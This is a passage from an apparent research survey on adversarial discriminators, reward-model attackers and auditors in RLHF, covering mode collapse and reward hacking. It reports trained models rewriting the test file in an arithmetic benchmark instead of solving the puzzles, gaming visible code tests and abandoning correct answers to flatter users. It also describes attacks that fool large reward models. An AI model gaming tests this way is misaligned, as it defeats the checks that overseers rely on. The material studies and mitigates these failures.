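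When the adversary keeps learning, the policy's objective keeps changing. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes the instability of adversarial training to optimising the policy against one reward model after another. Wu and colleagues slow the discriminator's training for this reason. After a warm-up, they update it only while the policy's average bonus over the last three updates is above 1.0. For a single output, a bonus of 1.0 means the discriminator estimates a probability of about 63% that the output is real.

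A formula determines a worst-case term, so there is no network for the policy to fool. The term can still fail if the assumed set of rewards is wrong, and no amount of training will reveal the error.

### Why a repaired reward still collapses

Suppose a reward-model attacker succeeds completely, so that the repaired score equals the true reward for every answer. The best policy still contains the exponential factor, and only the scores inside it have changed. In the 60/40 example, the score was right from the start, yet the policy gave the majority's answer 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1. A reward-model attacker therefore cannot prevent collapse on its own. It can reduce collapse that comes from a wrong score, for example when an AI judge has exaggerated a small difference in quality.

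Adversarial training may also make mode collapse worse. Bukharin and colleagues reason that answers far from the reward model's training data are probably bad, so their attacker looks for such answers. But an original story is also far from the training data. If the repaired reward model gives lower scores to unusual answers in general, the gap between its scores for usual and unusual stories widens, and the exponential magnifies that gap.

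To correct collapse, a method must therefore account for how often an answer is given as well as how good it is. A fixed score can do this only if the frequencies are already built into it. The corrective reward in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* has them built in, but to write it a developer must know how often the reference model gives each kind of answer and how often each kind should appear.

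Accounting for an answer's frequency is necessary but not sufficient to prevent mode collapse. The KL penalty accounts for it because the deduction, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), grows as an answer becomes more common. But in the 60/40 example, with β = 0.1 and scores of 0.405 and 0, the policy stops changing only when the popular answer reaches 98.3%. At that point the penalty takes 0.07 points from the popular answer and adds 0.34 to the other, so both are worth 0.34. Brekelmans and colleagues call this equality the indifference condition.

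The worst-case term of Liu and colleagues also depends on frequency, through χ², but it can still allow total collapse. Suppose the scarecrow pun scores 2.1, a hundred other jokes score 2.0 each, and the reference model tells all 101 equally often. For a policy that always tells the pun, χ² is 100. The pun's score is 10 standard deviations above the average, so Δ_proxy² is also 100, and the penalty is zero. This policy is optimal for any positive correlation, because the other jokes all have the same proxy score, so every reward function in the set must give the pun a higher reward than the average joke. The term removes the risk that the pun is secretly a bad joke, but it doesn't reward telling the others. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.1 would have limited the pun's share to 2.6%.

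Self-play does no better when a majority prefers one answer to each of the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies a game in which a player's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer to the opponent's. If one answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote (a Condorcet winner), the only equilibrium is for both players to give it every time. In the 60/40 example, the game without a KL penalty therefore ends with both players giving the majority answer 100% of the time. A majority of 51% has the same effect. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that always giving the Condorcet winner remains the only equilibrium under a wide range of other payoffs.

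The players vary their answers only if no answer beats every other in a majority vote, for instance when most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The game therefore does not preserve a minority's favourite answer if it loses every vote.

Debate has the same limitation for a simpler reason. The critic attacks the answer the judge sees, and a good pun is no harder to defend after the policy has repeated it many times. The reward could fall with repetition only if the judge also saw the policy's other answers.

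### Why a discriminator could restore variety

The discriminator differs from these because its training data change as the policy does. If p(y) is the frequency of an answer in the reference data, the best possible discriminator and the bonus it produces are

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y)) and −log(1 − D(y)) = log(1 + p(y)/π(y))

The bonus for an answer falls as the policy gives that answer more often. Suppose two answers appear 60/40 in the reference data but 98.3/1.7 in the policy's outputs. The common answer then earns a bonus of 0.48 and the rare one 3.20, so the policy gains by giving the rare one more often. When the policy's proportions match the data, both bonuses are 0.69 and this incentive disappears. The classifier judges one output at a time, but its bonus depends on frequency because it was trained on a sample in which the policy's common answer appears too often.

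If Cheng and colleagues' reward model learned only from pairs of golden answers and policy samples, its ideal score for a response y would be log(p(y)/π(y)) plus a constant, which also falls as the policy repeats y. The model also trains on human comparisons, which add an ordinary preference for the better answer, and the method still relies on a KL penalty to stop the policy from repeating one top-scoring response.

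How much variety a discriminator restores depends on its weight relative to the preference reward. Suppose the 60/40 example has a score gap of 0.405, no KL penalty and a perfect discriminator. At full weight, the two answers earn equal total reward when the policy gives the popular one 76% of the time. At a tenth of that weight, they earn equal reward when it gives the popular one 99.6% of the time. Choosing the weight involves much the same trade-off as choosing β.

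The adversary restores the variety of the reference data. If those data came from two AI teachers with similar habits, as in the Think lineage of Olmo 3, the bonus will hold the policy to the same habits. The effect also depends on the classifier's input. Wu and colleagues give theirs the chords without the melody, so that it learns what accompaniment sounds like in general. A policy that always played the same chords to a given melody, but different chords to different melodies, could match the data perfectly and earn the full bonus. Such a classifier protects across-prompt diversity but not per-prompt diversity.

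These calculations also assume a perfect classifier and a policy that converges. A real classifier learns from limited samples, and the policy may switch from one overused output to another as the classifier adapts. Some generative adversarial networks for images never generated the digit 4, even though they have the same ideal equilibrium, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly.

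## Discriminators that reward resemblance to reference data

Researchers have trained policies against discriminators on music, stories, program repair and ordinary chat. The evidence on variety comes from the music and story experiments, neither of which used a reward derived from human preferences.

### What the classifier pays for

The formula for the best possible classifier follows from its training objective. With equal numbers of examples from the reference data and from the policy, training chooses D(y) for each answer y to maximise

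p(y) · log D(y) + π(y) · log(1 − D(y))

The slope of this expression is p/D − π/(1 − D), which is zero at D = p/(p + π). No classifier can do better, because the two frequencies are the only evidence of where an answer came from. At this D, the bonus −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + p/π).

Suppose the two answers in the 60/40 example appear equally often in the reference data, but the policy gives the popular one 98.3% of the time and the rare one 1.7%. The classifier then estimates a 34% probability that the popular answer came from the reference data, and 97% for the rare one. The popular answer's bonus is 0.41 and the rare answer's is 3.41, about eight times as large.

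The average bonus moves much less, because the policy so seldom collects the large one. It is 0.46 for the collapsed policy and 0.69 for one that gives both answers equally often, a difference of 0.23 points. A policy that has dropped the rare answer altogether still averages 0.41. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, derive the general formula:

average bonus = log 2 − KL(π ‖ m), where m(y) = (p(y) + π(y)) / 2

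The divergence is an average over the policy's answers, as in the ordinary KL penalty. An answer the policy never gives therefore adds nothing to the average, however common it is in the reference data.

### Chords for a live melody

Wu and colleagues ran the most complete test of whether such a bonus preserves variety. They applied their method, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), to a small eight-layer transformer that accompanies melodies, not to a language model. At every sixteenth note, the model chooses a chord having seen only the melody and chords so far, so it has to guess what the player will play next. They first trained it to imitate about 23,000 pop and folk songs from three collections, then ran 1,000 reinforcement learning updates.

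The reward is the sum of three equally weighted parts. The first is a coherence score from models trained to match melodies with their real chords. The second penalizes long silences, early stops, invalid output and repeated chords, and the third is the discriminator's bonus. Nobody compared pairs of accompaniments and chose the better one, so this is not preference-based alignment, but a policy can exploit the learned coherence score in the same way as a reward learned from preferences.

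Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of moments at which the melody note belongs to the chord being played. They measured diversity with a Vendi score over the whole set of accompaniments. The table also includes ReaLchords, an earlier model for the same task that was trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. The last two columns are for Wikifonia, a collection not used to train the chord models.

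| Model | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs' own chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The two GAPT rows differ only in the discriminator, so comparing them isolates its effect. Without it, reinforcement learning improved harmony but removed about 30% of the imitation model's variety. Adding the discriminator recovered two thirds of that loss without reducing harmony. Both versions used an entropy bonus, so the bonus did not prevent the loss at the small weight Wu and colleagues gave it.

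The result also holds across three random seeds. Diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. The harmony gain is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between seeds. When GRPO replaced the original reinforcement-learning algorithm, diversity fell further without the discriminator (to 16.9) but recovered just as well with it (to 26.6).

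The average number of different notes per chord is a simpler statistic that supports the same conclusion. It is almost exactly three for the two models trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator, as it would be if they used only plain triads. It is 3.18 for GAPT, 3.22 for the imitation model and 3.28 for the real songs.

On Wikifonia, the imitation model's chords were more varied than those in the songs, the chords from the model without a discriminator were less varied, and GAPT's were about as varied as the songs'. More variety is not always better, since the imitation model's chords also fitted the melody worst.

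Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator 40 times in the first 200 policy updates of this run but only 27 times in the remaining 800, because they froze it whenever the policy's bonus was low. A discriminator that gets too far ahead of the policy rejects everything the policy produces, so its reward no longer distinguishes outputs that are closer to real music. The policy therefore trained against an almost fixed discriminator for most of the run, yet it still did not fall back into two-chord accompaniment.

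When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the policy found another exploit. It began to produce sequences that broke the format for starting and holding a chord, and the output was so degenerate that the team could not report meaningful scores. Every song in the reference data follows that format, so a good classifier should have caught this at once. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1. The adversary preserved variety, but it took a hand-written rule to stop this reward hacking.

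Doubling the weight of the adversarial bonus did not help either. Harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456, and diversity did not rise. With too much weight on the bonus, the policy optimizes for the classifier's score and the melody gets worse.

### What the musicians compared

Wu and colleagues also had 12 experienced musicians, most with more than ten years of practice, play with the models on a keyboard. Each musician tried three unnamed systems in varying order and did three short tasks with each. They played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway, and then improvised while watching the model's upcoming chords. After each system, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the harmony matched, how fast the model adapted and how much control they felt.

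GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control, but not for how well the harmony matched. In the recorded sessions, its diversity was 11.8, compared with 9.8 for ReaLchords and 12.5 for the imitation model.

The musicians preferred GAPT to ReaLchords, but they never played with the version of GAPT that lacks the discriminator, so their ratings cannot show whether the discriminator was the reason. ReaLchords also has no entropy bonus and was trained on only one of the three song collections. The simulations do isolate the discriminator's effect.

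The results were mostly similar when the partner was a second model that improvised the melody, with both models adapting to each other. Diversity was 12.9 for GAPT and 5.7 without the discriminator. However, the imitation model did at least as well as GAPT on both measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that the partner had been trained to be accommodating, so the imitation model did not need to recover from surprises. With human partners, the imitation model's harmony was the worst of the three.

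### One reference per prompt

The diversity figures compare accompaniments to different melodies, so they would miss a loss of diversity among accompaniments to the same melody. A discriminator that is given only the chords would miss it too. When Wu and colleagues also gave the discriminator the melody, diversity on the test songs dropped from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords.

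If so, there is a deeper problem, because each melody in the data comes with only one real accompaniment. A classifier that has memorised that accompaniment will reward the policy for reproducing it, which works against diversity among answers to the same prompt. Protecting that diversity would require several reference answers per prompt, or a classifier that generalises well from similar prompts. Demonstration datasets for language models also usually have one answer per prompt.

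### Stories, and a test that the model could edit

Damani and colleagues applied the idea to language models with up to eight billion parameters. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies two numbers:

reward = correct(y) · D(φ(y), x)

The first is 1 if the answer y passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. The second is the classifier's estimate of how likely the answer is to have come from the demonstrations. The function φ extracts the part of the answer that the classifier receives.

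They use D itself as the reward instead of −log(1 − D) because D cannot exceed 1. In the example with two equally common reference answers, the popular answer earns 0.34 and the rare one 0.97, about three times as much instead of eight. This weakens the incentive to vary, but training is steadier because a rare answer no longer causes a sudden jump in the reward.

Multiplying the task reward by the classifier's score, instead of adding them, matters when cheating is easy. Suppose a policy can solve 20% of its puzzles honestly, cheating always earns the full task reward of 1, and the classifier scores honest answers 0.5 and cheating ones 0.05. Cheating would earn 1.05 and an honest attempt 0.70 on average if the two rewards were added, but 0.05 and 0.10 if they were multiplied.

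Damani and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it. The instructions say to leave the test file unchanged, but the check runs whatever test the model returns. A three-billion-parameter model trained only on the check soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. With the classifier, it solved 60% of the puzzles, up from 20%, and rewrote the test in about 1% of its answers. Without the classifier, it rewrote the test in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty, though the strongest penalty they tried (β = 0.01) was weak.

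Around step 30 the model began to edit the tests more often, but the rate then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues think the classifier learned to label edited tests as the model's work once they became common. An adversary that keeps learning is supposed to adapt in this way, whereas GAPT's classifier accepted malformed chords.

Their theory does not quite predict the 1%. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them also cheat. A policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would cheat in about a tenth of its answers, and even a perfect classifier could not tell those answers from the demonstrations. Perhaps the policy's edits looked different from those in the demonstrations, or the classifier learned to penalize edited tests in general. Either would be an error that happened to reduce cheating, so a developer cannot count on it.

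The story experiment is closer to preference-based alignment, because its "check" is an AI judge that compares the model's story with a human one for the same prompt. The human stories came from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Training with the classifier raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge than the one used in training. Reinforcement learning without the classifier had a marginally higher win rate, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, while the other methods' stories almost never were.

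To measure variety, Damani and colleagues sampled 200 stories and had a language model label each one on 15 features, such as genre, tone and type of ending. They computed the entropy of each feature's labels and the distance from the human distribution. Training without the classifier gave the lowest entropy and the greatest distance. VARL kept more of the variety and stayed closer to the human stories, but its win rate was slightly lower.

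This test is somewhat circular because VARL was trained directly on much of what the test measures. The classifier is given only short descriptions of the stories, which cover plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and several of the test's 15 features measure the same things. A hundred stories could differ in genre and tone and still share a heroine's name or a stock phrase, and neither the classifier nor the test would detect this. The test also pools stories from different prompts, so it shows little about how much the stories would vary if a user gave the same prompt twice.

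Damani and colleagues used the descriptions because a classifier that read whole stories relied mainly on their length, and the policy's stories swung between much longer and much shorter as the policy adapted to the classifier. A classifier uses whatever difference is easiest to detect, which is often not the one the developer cares about.

In the program-repair experiment, the easily detected difference, edit size, happened to be useful. The model had to fix bugs in Python programs. When trained with only unit tests as a reward, it tended to rewrite the whole program, though the prompt told it not to. VARL matched the accuracy of unit-test training, about 65% compared with 50% before training, while changing about as much code as human programmers do. A policy trained on the classifier alone also made small edits but fixed no more bugs than before training. Edit size is much easier to see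 in an example than whether the program works.

### Adding a discriminator to preference training

The methods built for preference data provide less evidence about variety. *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, an early example, trains the reward model to prefer golden answers to the policy's samples. Over three rounds of adversarial training, the reward model became steadily better at predicting human choices, and both GPT-4 and human evaluators favoured the resulting policies, but these results measure quality.

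The adversarially trained reward model had a slightly higher calibration error, meaning that its confidence matched the actual rate of agreement less well. The error rose considerably in a variant with a different adversarial loss. An adversary can therefore improve a reward model's ranking of answers while making the gaps between their scores less reliable. If the reward model is overconfident, it exaggerates small preferences, and the exponential factor in the policy's optimum exaggerates them again, which could contribute to collapse.

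Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, add discriminators to DPO and to SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. Their method, GANPO, does not look at text. It compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads an answer. The policy and the reference model both read the same stored answers, and the loss becomes

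L = L_DPO + λ · 𝔻(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here p_θ and p_ref are the distributions of the two models' hidden states, and 𝔻 is a divergence that the discriminators estimate. One discriminator handles the answers that people chose, and another handles the answers they rejected. The method compares hidden states because a penalty on words can treat "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" as far apart and "Hi there" and "Hit there" as close.

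The gains were consistent but small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended instructions, adding GANPO to DPO raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.2% for a two-billion-parameter model and from 33.9% to 35.2% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Answer length barely changed. The advantage grew at higher sampling temperatures, where the answers from DPO alone deteriorated faster. This could indirectly help developers get more varied answers, since they could raise the temperature further before quality breaks down.

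Jiang and colleagues describe the adversarial term as a constraint against mode collapse, but their main experiments do not measure diversity. The mechanism gives little reason to expect much protection, because the discriminators never receive answers that the policy wrote and so cannot directly detect repetition in them. Any protection GANPO offers must come from keeping the policy's internal workings close to the reference model's, which is the same kind of protection that a KL penalty offers.

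On answers sampled at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, where text becomes erratic, an ordinary reward model's scores had correlations of 0.14 and −0.50 with those of a stronger reward model. The discriminator's scores had correlations of 0.59 and 0.52. This suggests that the discriminator detects bad text far from the training data better than the reward model does, which is relevant to reward hacking. But no policy had been trained to fool the discriminator on those answers, and a score is much more trustworthy before a policy has been optimised against it.

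Qian, An and colleagues (2025), in *AAPA*, use the word "adversarial" more loosely still. Their discriminator stays fixed throughout training, so nothing in the method opposes the policy. For each prompt, an existing model called POLAR compares the policy's answer with one written in advance by a much larger teacher model. Its output r becomes a score of

1 − 8 · (σ(r) − ½)²

The score is 1 when r is 0, meaning the two answers look as though the same model wrote them, and about −0.64 when r is 3 or −3. An answer's score does not depend on how often the policy has given it, so a policy that has learned one teacher-like reply to each prompt can repeat it indefinitely at full reward. The method may therefore reduce per-prompt diversity, though Qian and colleagues did not measure this. They did report that the policy's log-likelihood distribution became narrower and closer to the teacher's, which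 they counted as a success.

The full method, which uses a discriminator and runs supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, has reported gains over reinforcement learning alone on tests of instruction following. The gains were 5.8 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 3.8 points for one with four billion. Compared with the same two stages without the discriminator, they were 2.5 and 0.9 points. Part of the benefit may have little to do with meaning, since in one control, a bonus for merely matching the teacher's answer length scored 89.7 on IFEval with the larger model, compared with 88.5 for the full method.

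In their most relevant experiment, Qian and colleagues trained the smaller model against a learned reward model with 20 billion parameters, a set-up that invites reward hacking. Without the discriminator, the model's instruction-following score fell from 56.6 to 42.0 after a third of the data and to 16.7 after two thirds, while the reward kept rising. With the discriminator, the scores at the same points were 43.8 and 19.6. The model with the discriminator still lost about two thirds of its original score, so it seems fairer to say that the discriminator hardly slowed the collapse than to call this a mitigation of reward hacking, as Qian and colleagues do.

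### Why adversarial training can lose variety

The main objection to using discriminators against mode collapse is that adversarial networks are themselves known for it. The formula for the average bonus shows how little a policy can lose by dropping a kind of answer. Suppose a policy matches the reference data perfectly, except that it never gives one kind of answer that makes up 1% of the data. Its average bonus is log 1.99 instead of log 2, a loss of 0.005 points. A very small gain in preference reward would outweigh that loss. The missing kind of answer would earn an enormous bonus, but the policy never receives it because it never gives that answer.

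A policy can also cycle between outputs. Suppose the reference data contain the scarecrow pun and the snail joke equally often, and the policy always tells the pun. The classifier learns to mark the pun as the model's work, so the policy switches to the snail joke. The classifier then learns to mark the snail joke instead, and the policy switches back. The policy never mixes the two jokes, even though each switch is the right response to the current classifier. Damani and colleagues list this cycling among the common failures of adversarial training.

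To counter this, Damani and colleagues draw half of the model outputs in each classifier batch from recent outputs and half from a random sample of everything the policy has produced so far. In the example, suppose the policy now tells only the snail joke but told both jokes equally often in the past. Without the old outputs, the classifier's reward is 0.33 for the snail and 1 for the pun, so the policy may switch completely again. With them, the rewards are 0.40 and 0.67, which still encourages the policy to bring back the pun but gives it much less incentive to abandon the snail. Damani and colleagues also stop updating the classifier while its accuracy on new outputs is 80% or higher. They say that these measures reduced the instability but did not remove it.

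Adversarial training has also had discouraging results on text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Massimo Caccia and colleagues, 2018) compared adversarially trained text generators with models trained by ordinary imitation. Changing the sampling temperature trades variety against quality, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole range of temperatures. Over that range, the imitation models were better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial methods for generating sequences had largely fallen out of favour before they returned to them.

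Defenders reply that the discriminator now has a narrower role. In those earlier systems, the generator had to learn most of what text should look like from the discriminator. In post-training, a large model already writes well, another reward guides its improvement, and the discriminator only has to signal when the model's outputs start to look unlike the reference data. This distinction is reasonable, but many of the older generators also began with some imitation training, so starting from a pretrained model cannot be the whole difference.

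The chord experiment fits both sides of the dispute. The model trained by imitation alone was the most varied, as the critics would expect. But the developers wanted better harmony than imitation gave, and the discriminator let them get it with less loss of variety. The evidence so far is that a discriminator can slow the loss of variety during reinforcement learning. Wu et al. and Damani et al. both started from models that were still varied, and neither tried to restore a collapsed policy.

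Restoring an answer that has become rare would probably be harder than preserving it, because the discriminator can reward an answer only when it appears among the samples. With eight samples per prompt, an answer that the policy gives 1.7% of the time appears in about 13% of groups. At 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1%. Developers who want to use a discriminator against mode collapse would therefore do better to add it at the start of preference training than after the collapse.

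### What the reference data decide

The choice of reference data largely determines what a discriminator can achieve. The human stories in the experiment by Damani and colleagues came from the better-rated posts on one Reddit forum. A policy that matched them perfectly would have the range of popular Reddit fiction, which is wider than a collapsed model's but still leaves out a great deal.

Researchers disagree about where the reference data should come from. Qian and colleagues use answers from a model with 235 billion parameters, though these answers do not always follow the prompt's instructions. Jiang and colleagues argue against using a strong teacher because its outputs are so unlike the policy's that a classifier can separate the two by superficial style, and it then stops giving useful guidance. They use the reference model instead and acknowledge that the policy may inherit its defects.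 If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed that model, its hidden states cannot give the policy information about what was lost.

Human data avoid both problems, but the classifier will still penalise a policy that learns to write better answers than those in the data. VARL limits the harm by giving wrong answers no reward, so a policy cannot earn reward by imitating human mistakes that the check would catch. Among correct answers, however, the classifier penalises an unusually elegant program as much as an unusually clumsy one.

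The data also determine which kinds of reward hacking a discriminator can catch. Rewriting a test file is easy to catch because nine out of ten demonstrations leave the file unchanged. A false argument that leads to a correct result is harder to catch, and in the puzzle and program-repair experiments the discriminator could not have caught one, because Damani and colleagues removed the model's reasoning from its input. Flattery is harder still, because if a third of the reference answers flatter the user, the discriminator gives the policy no incentive to flatter less often than that.

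## Adversaries that search for errors in the reward model

A reward-model attacker tests the reward scores instead of comparing answers with reference data. Other methods use no attacker and train the policy on the lowest scores consistent with the preference data. All of these methods target reward hacking, and their experiments measure little else.

### Training a model to write bad answers that score well

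Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' method, trains an attacker to write answers that score high on the target, the reward model that developers want to repair, and low on a comparison model. The comparison model's score counts about ten times as much as the target's. The attacker starts as an ordinary instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters. It receives a large penalty for any answer that the target scores below its average for the starting model's answers, so it gains nothing from text that both models score low.

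Each part of this reward matters. One experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and counted an attack as successful only if the target scored it above average and the larger model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of prompts. With equal weight on the target and comparison models, the rate fell to 16%, probably because the attacker could then earn a high reward from good answers that the target scored higher than the comparison model did. Without the threshold on the target's score, no attack succeeded.

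Bukharin and colleagues then keep an answer only if the weighted gap between the two models' scores is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average gap for ordinary answers. Skipping this step lowered the success rate to 73%.

Each remaining answer becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer from the starting model that the target scored above average for that prompt. No person checks these labels. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds the attacks stopped working, though the reward model may still have had errors that the attacker couldn't find.

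### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models of the time. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method, without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer and the people preferred the other one. The table compares Adv-RM with two simpler attacks. One trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, and the other replaces words with synonyms.

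| Reward model | Adv-RM | Over-trained policy | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

This is good evidence that an adversary can find answers that even very large reward models misjudge. AI judges recognized these errors less reliably than people did. Llama 405B, a large open model, counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successes, while people counted 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks fool AI judges too. If so, a developer who replaced the reward model with an AI judge would still face some of the same errors.

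The attacker may not find the errors that ordinary training exploits. Bukharin and colleagues report that the over-trained policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting, while the attacker's answers contained gibberish or had no punctuation. Ordinary training may seldom produce text like the attacker's. The exploits it does find can look acceptable when read individually, as with the stories containing "galactic" in the experiments of Baldo and colleagues. A reward model that has learned to reject gibberish may still reward such exploits.

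The attacks also transferred poorly between reward models. Some transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. Developers would therefore have to attack their own reward model rather than rely on a shared list of exploits.

### What the repaired reward models gained

A repaired reward model is useful only if it produces better policies. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies with eight billion parameters on human preference data and tracked their quality on 128 held-out prompts with two AI judges and a large reward model. With the repaired reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF. In the experiment with a simulated true reward, peak quality rose only slightly.

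Adv-RM thus mainly postpones over-optimisation. The delay protects developers who train for too long because they cannot measure the true reward. A developer who could measure it would stop training at its peak and gain little from Adv-RM.

Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours in these experiments, three times as many as ordinary RLHF, which took 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM needs more compute because each of its two rounds requires its own attacker and its own new reward model. Adding answers written for other prompts to the reward model's training data takes much less compute and was a strong competitor, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

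Generating more adversarial examples would not help, because adding more than about 1,000 did harm. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples vary too little, so the reward model over-fits to a few strange kinds of text. They did not test this by varying the diversity of a fixed number of examples, but the attacker's reward makes it plausible. It has no term for variety, and its heavy weight on the comparison model magnifies small differences. If the comparison model gives two kinds of gibberish scores of −1.0 and −1.1, a weight of 10 turns the gap into a full point, and the attacker settles on the lower-scoring kind. Bukharin and colleagues also did not measure whether policies trained on the repaired reward model kept their answers varied.

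### A second model that detects exploits

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), the method of Beigi and colleagues, leaves the reward model as it is and adds a detector. Their Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer is genuinely good. Their Hacker, which starts from the same SFT model as the eventual policy, trains on

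r(x,y) + 0.5 · log A(x,y) − 0.1 · KL

The middle term, the penalty for detection, subtracts 0.05 points when A is 0.9 and 1.15 points when A is 0.1. Meanwhile, the Auditor is trained to give high values to answers that people preferred and low values to the Hacker's answers.

Beigi and colleagues keep a store of 1,000 exploits that once evaded the Auditor and mix them into its training data so that it doesn't forget them. With a store of 250, the final policy gamed its programming tests in 25.0% of cases, compared with 18.4% for a store of 1,000.

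Like Adv-RM, the method works only if something pushes the adversary towards bad answers. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Hacker on the score that the policy later receives, the share of its answers that were confirmed exploits fell from 71% to 44%. Good answers also score well, so the Hacker drifted towards writing them.

In the second stage, the Auditor stops learning and the policy trains on a gated reward:

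r(x,y) · A(x,y)^γ

The exponent γ is 2 for flattery and length and 3 for programming. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 known exploits with similarly high scores, the reward model averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor averaged 0.82 and 0.19, respectively. With γ = 2, two answers with these average values would receive gated rewards of 0.61 and 0.03. At the KL penalty that Beigi and colleagues used, β = 0.05, the gate raises the optimal policy's preference for the genuine answer over an equally common exploit from 1.5:1 to about 100,000:1.

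Beigi and colleagues also ran Adv-RM as a baseline, providing an outside test of that method. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and the gaming rate is the share of programs that exploit the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% |
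| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM also helped in tests that its inventors did not run, cutting both rates by about 20 points. The finding that auditing worked better is less reliable, because the researchers who ran the comparison had designed the auditing method. No independent team appears to have repeated the auditing results.

Auditing did not make the policy less useful. On the older Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of programs that passed hidden tests from 34.2% under ordinary RLHF to 35.8%, and helpfulness stayed about the same. But the audited policy still gamed the tests in 19.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the SFT model before reinforcement learning, so many exploits were still getting past the gate.

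### Assumptions behind the gate

The Auditor learns what a good answer looks like from answers that people preferred. Some of those answers were preferred because they flattered the labeller, and an Auditor trained on them would learn to classify flattering answers as genuine. Beigi and colleagues rely on ground-truth checks of the positive examples to keep such cases out. This works for factual questions and for programs with hidden tests, but the sleep question has no answer key. Where one exists, developers could also put the check directly into the reward, at least for the same prompts.

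Freezing the Auditor relies on the policy not finding exploits that the Hacker missed. But the Hacker's KL penalty and training length limited its search, and the 19.6% gaming rate suggests that the policy found exploits the Auditor did not catch. An experiment that retrained the Auditor during the second stage would show how much harm the freeze does, though Beigi and colleagues expect the moving target to destabilise training.

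Multiplication also assumes that rewards are positive. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so a raw score can be negative. If a suspicious answer scores −2 and A is 0.19, the gate raises its reward to −0.07. This problem does not arise for the scores in the detection test, which lay between 0 and 1, but a developer who applied the gate to raw scores would increase the reward for some of the exploits it was meant to punish.

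The gate could also make the policy's answers less varied. Suppose two good answers both score 0.9, and the Auditor gives them 0.95 and 0.82. Their gated rewards are 0.81 and 0.61. At β = 0.05, that gap makes the first answer about 60 times as likely as the second if the reference model gave them equally often. A difference in the Auditor's confidence would therefore greatly reduce variety even if it had little to do with quality. Beigi and colleagues measured flattery, length, gaming and usefulness, but not diversity.

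### From one exploit to another

Defences against hacking have to work on exploits that the adversary never found. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Beigi and colleagues tested this by training the Auditor on one kind of exploit and measuring how well it detected others. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor gives a randomly chosen genuine answer a higher value than a randomly chosen exploit, so 0.5 is chance.

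| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

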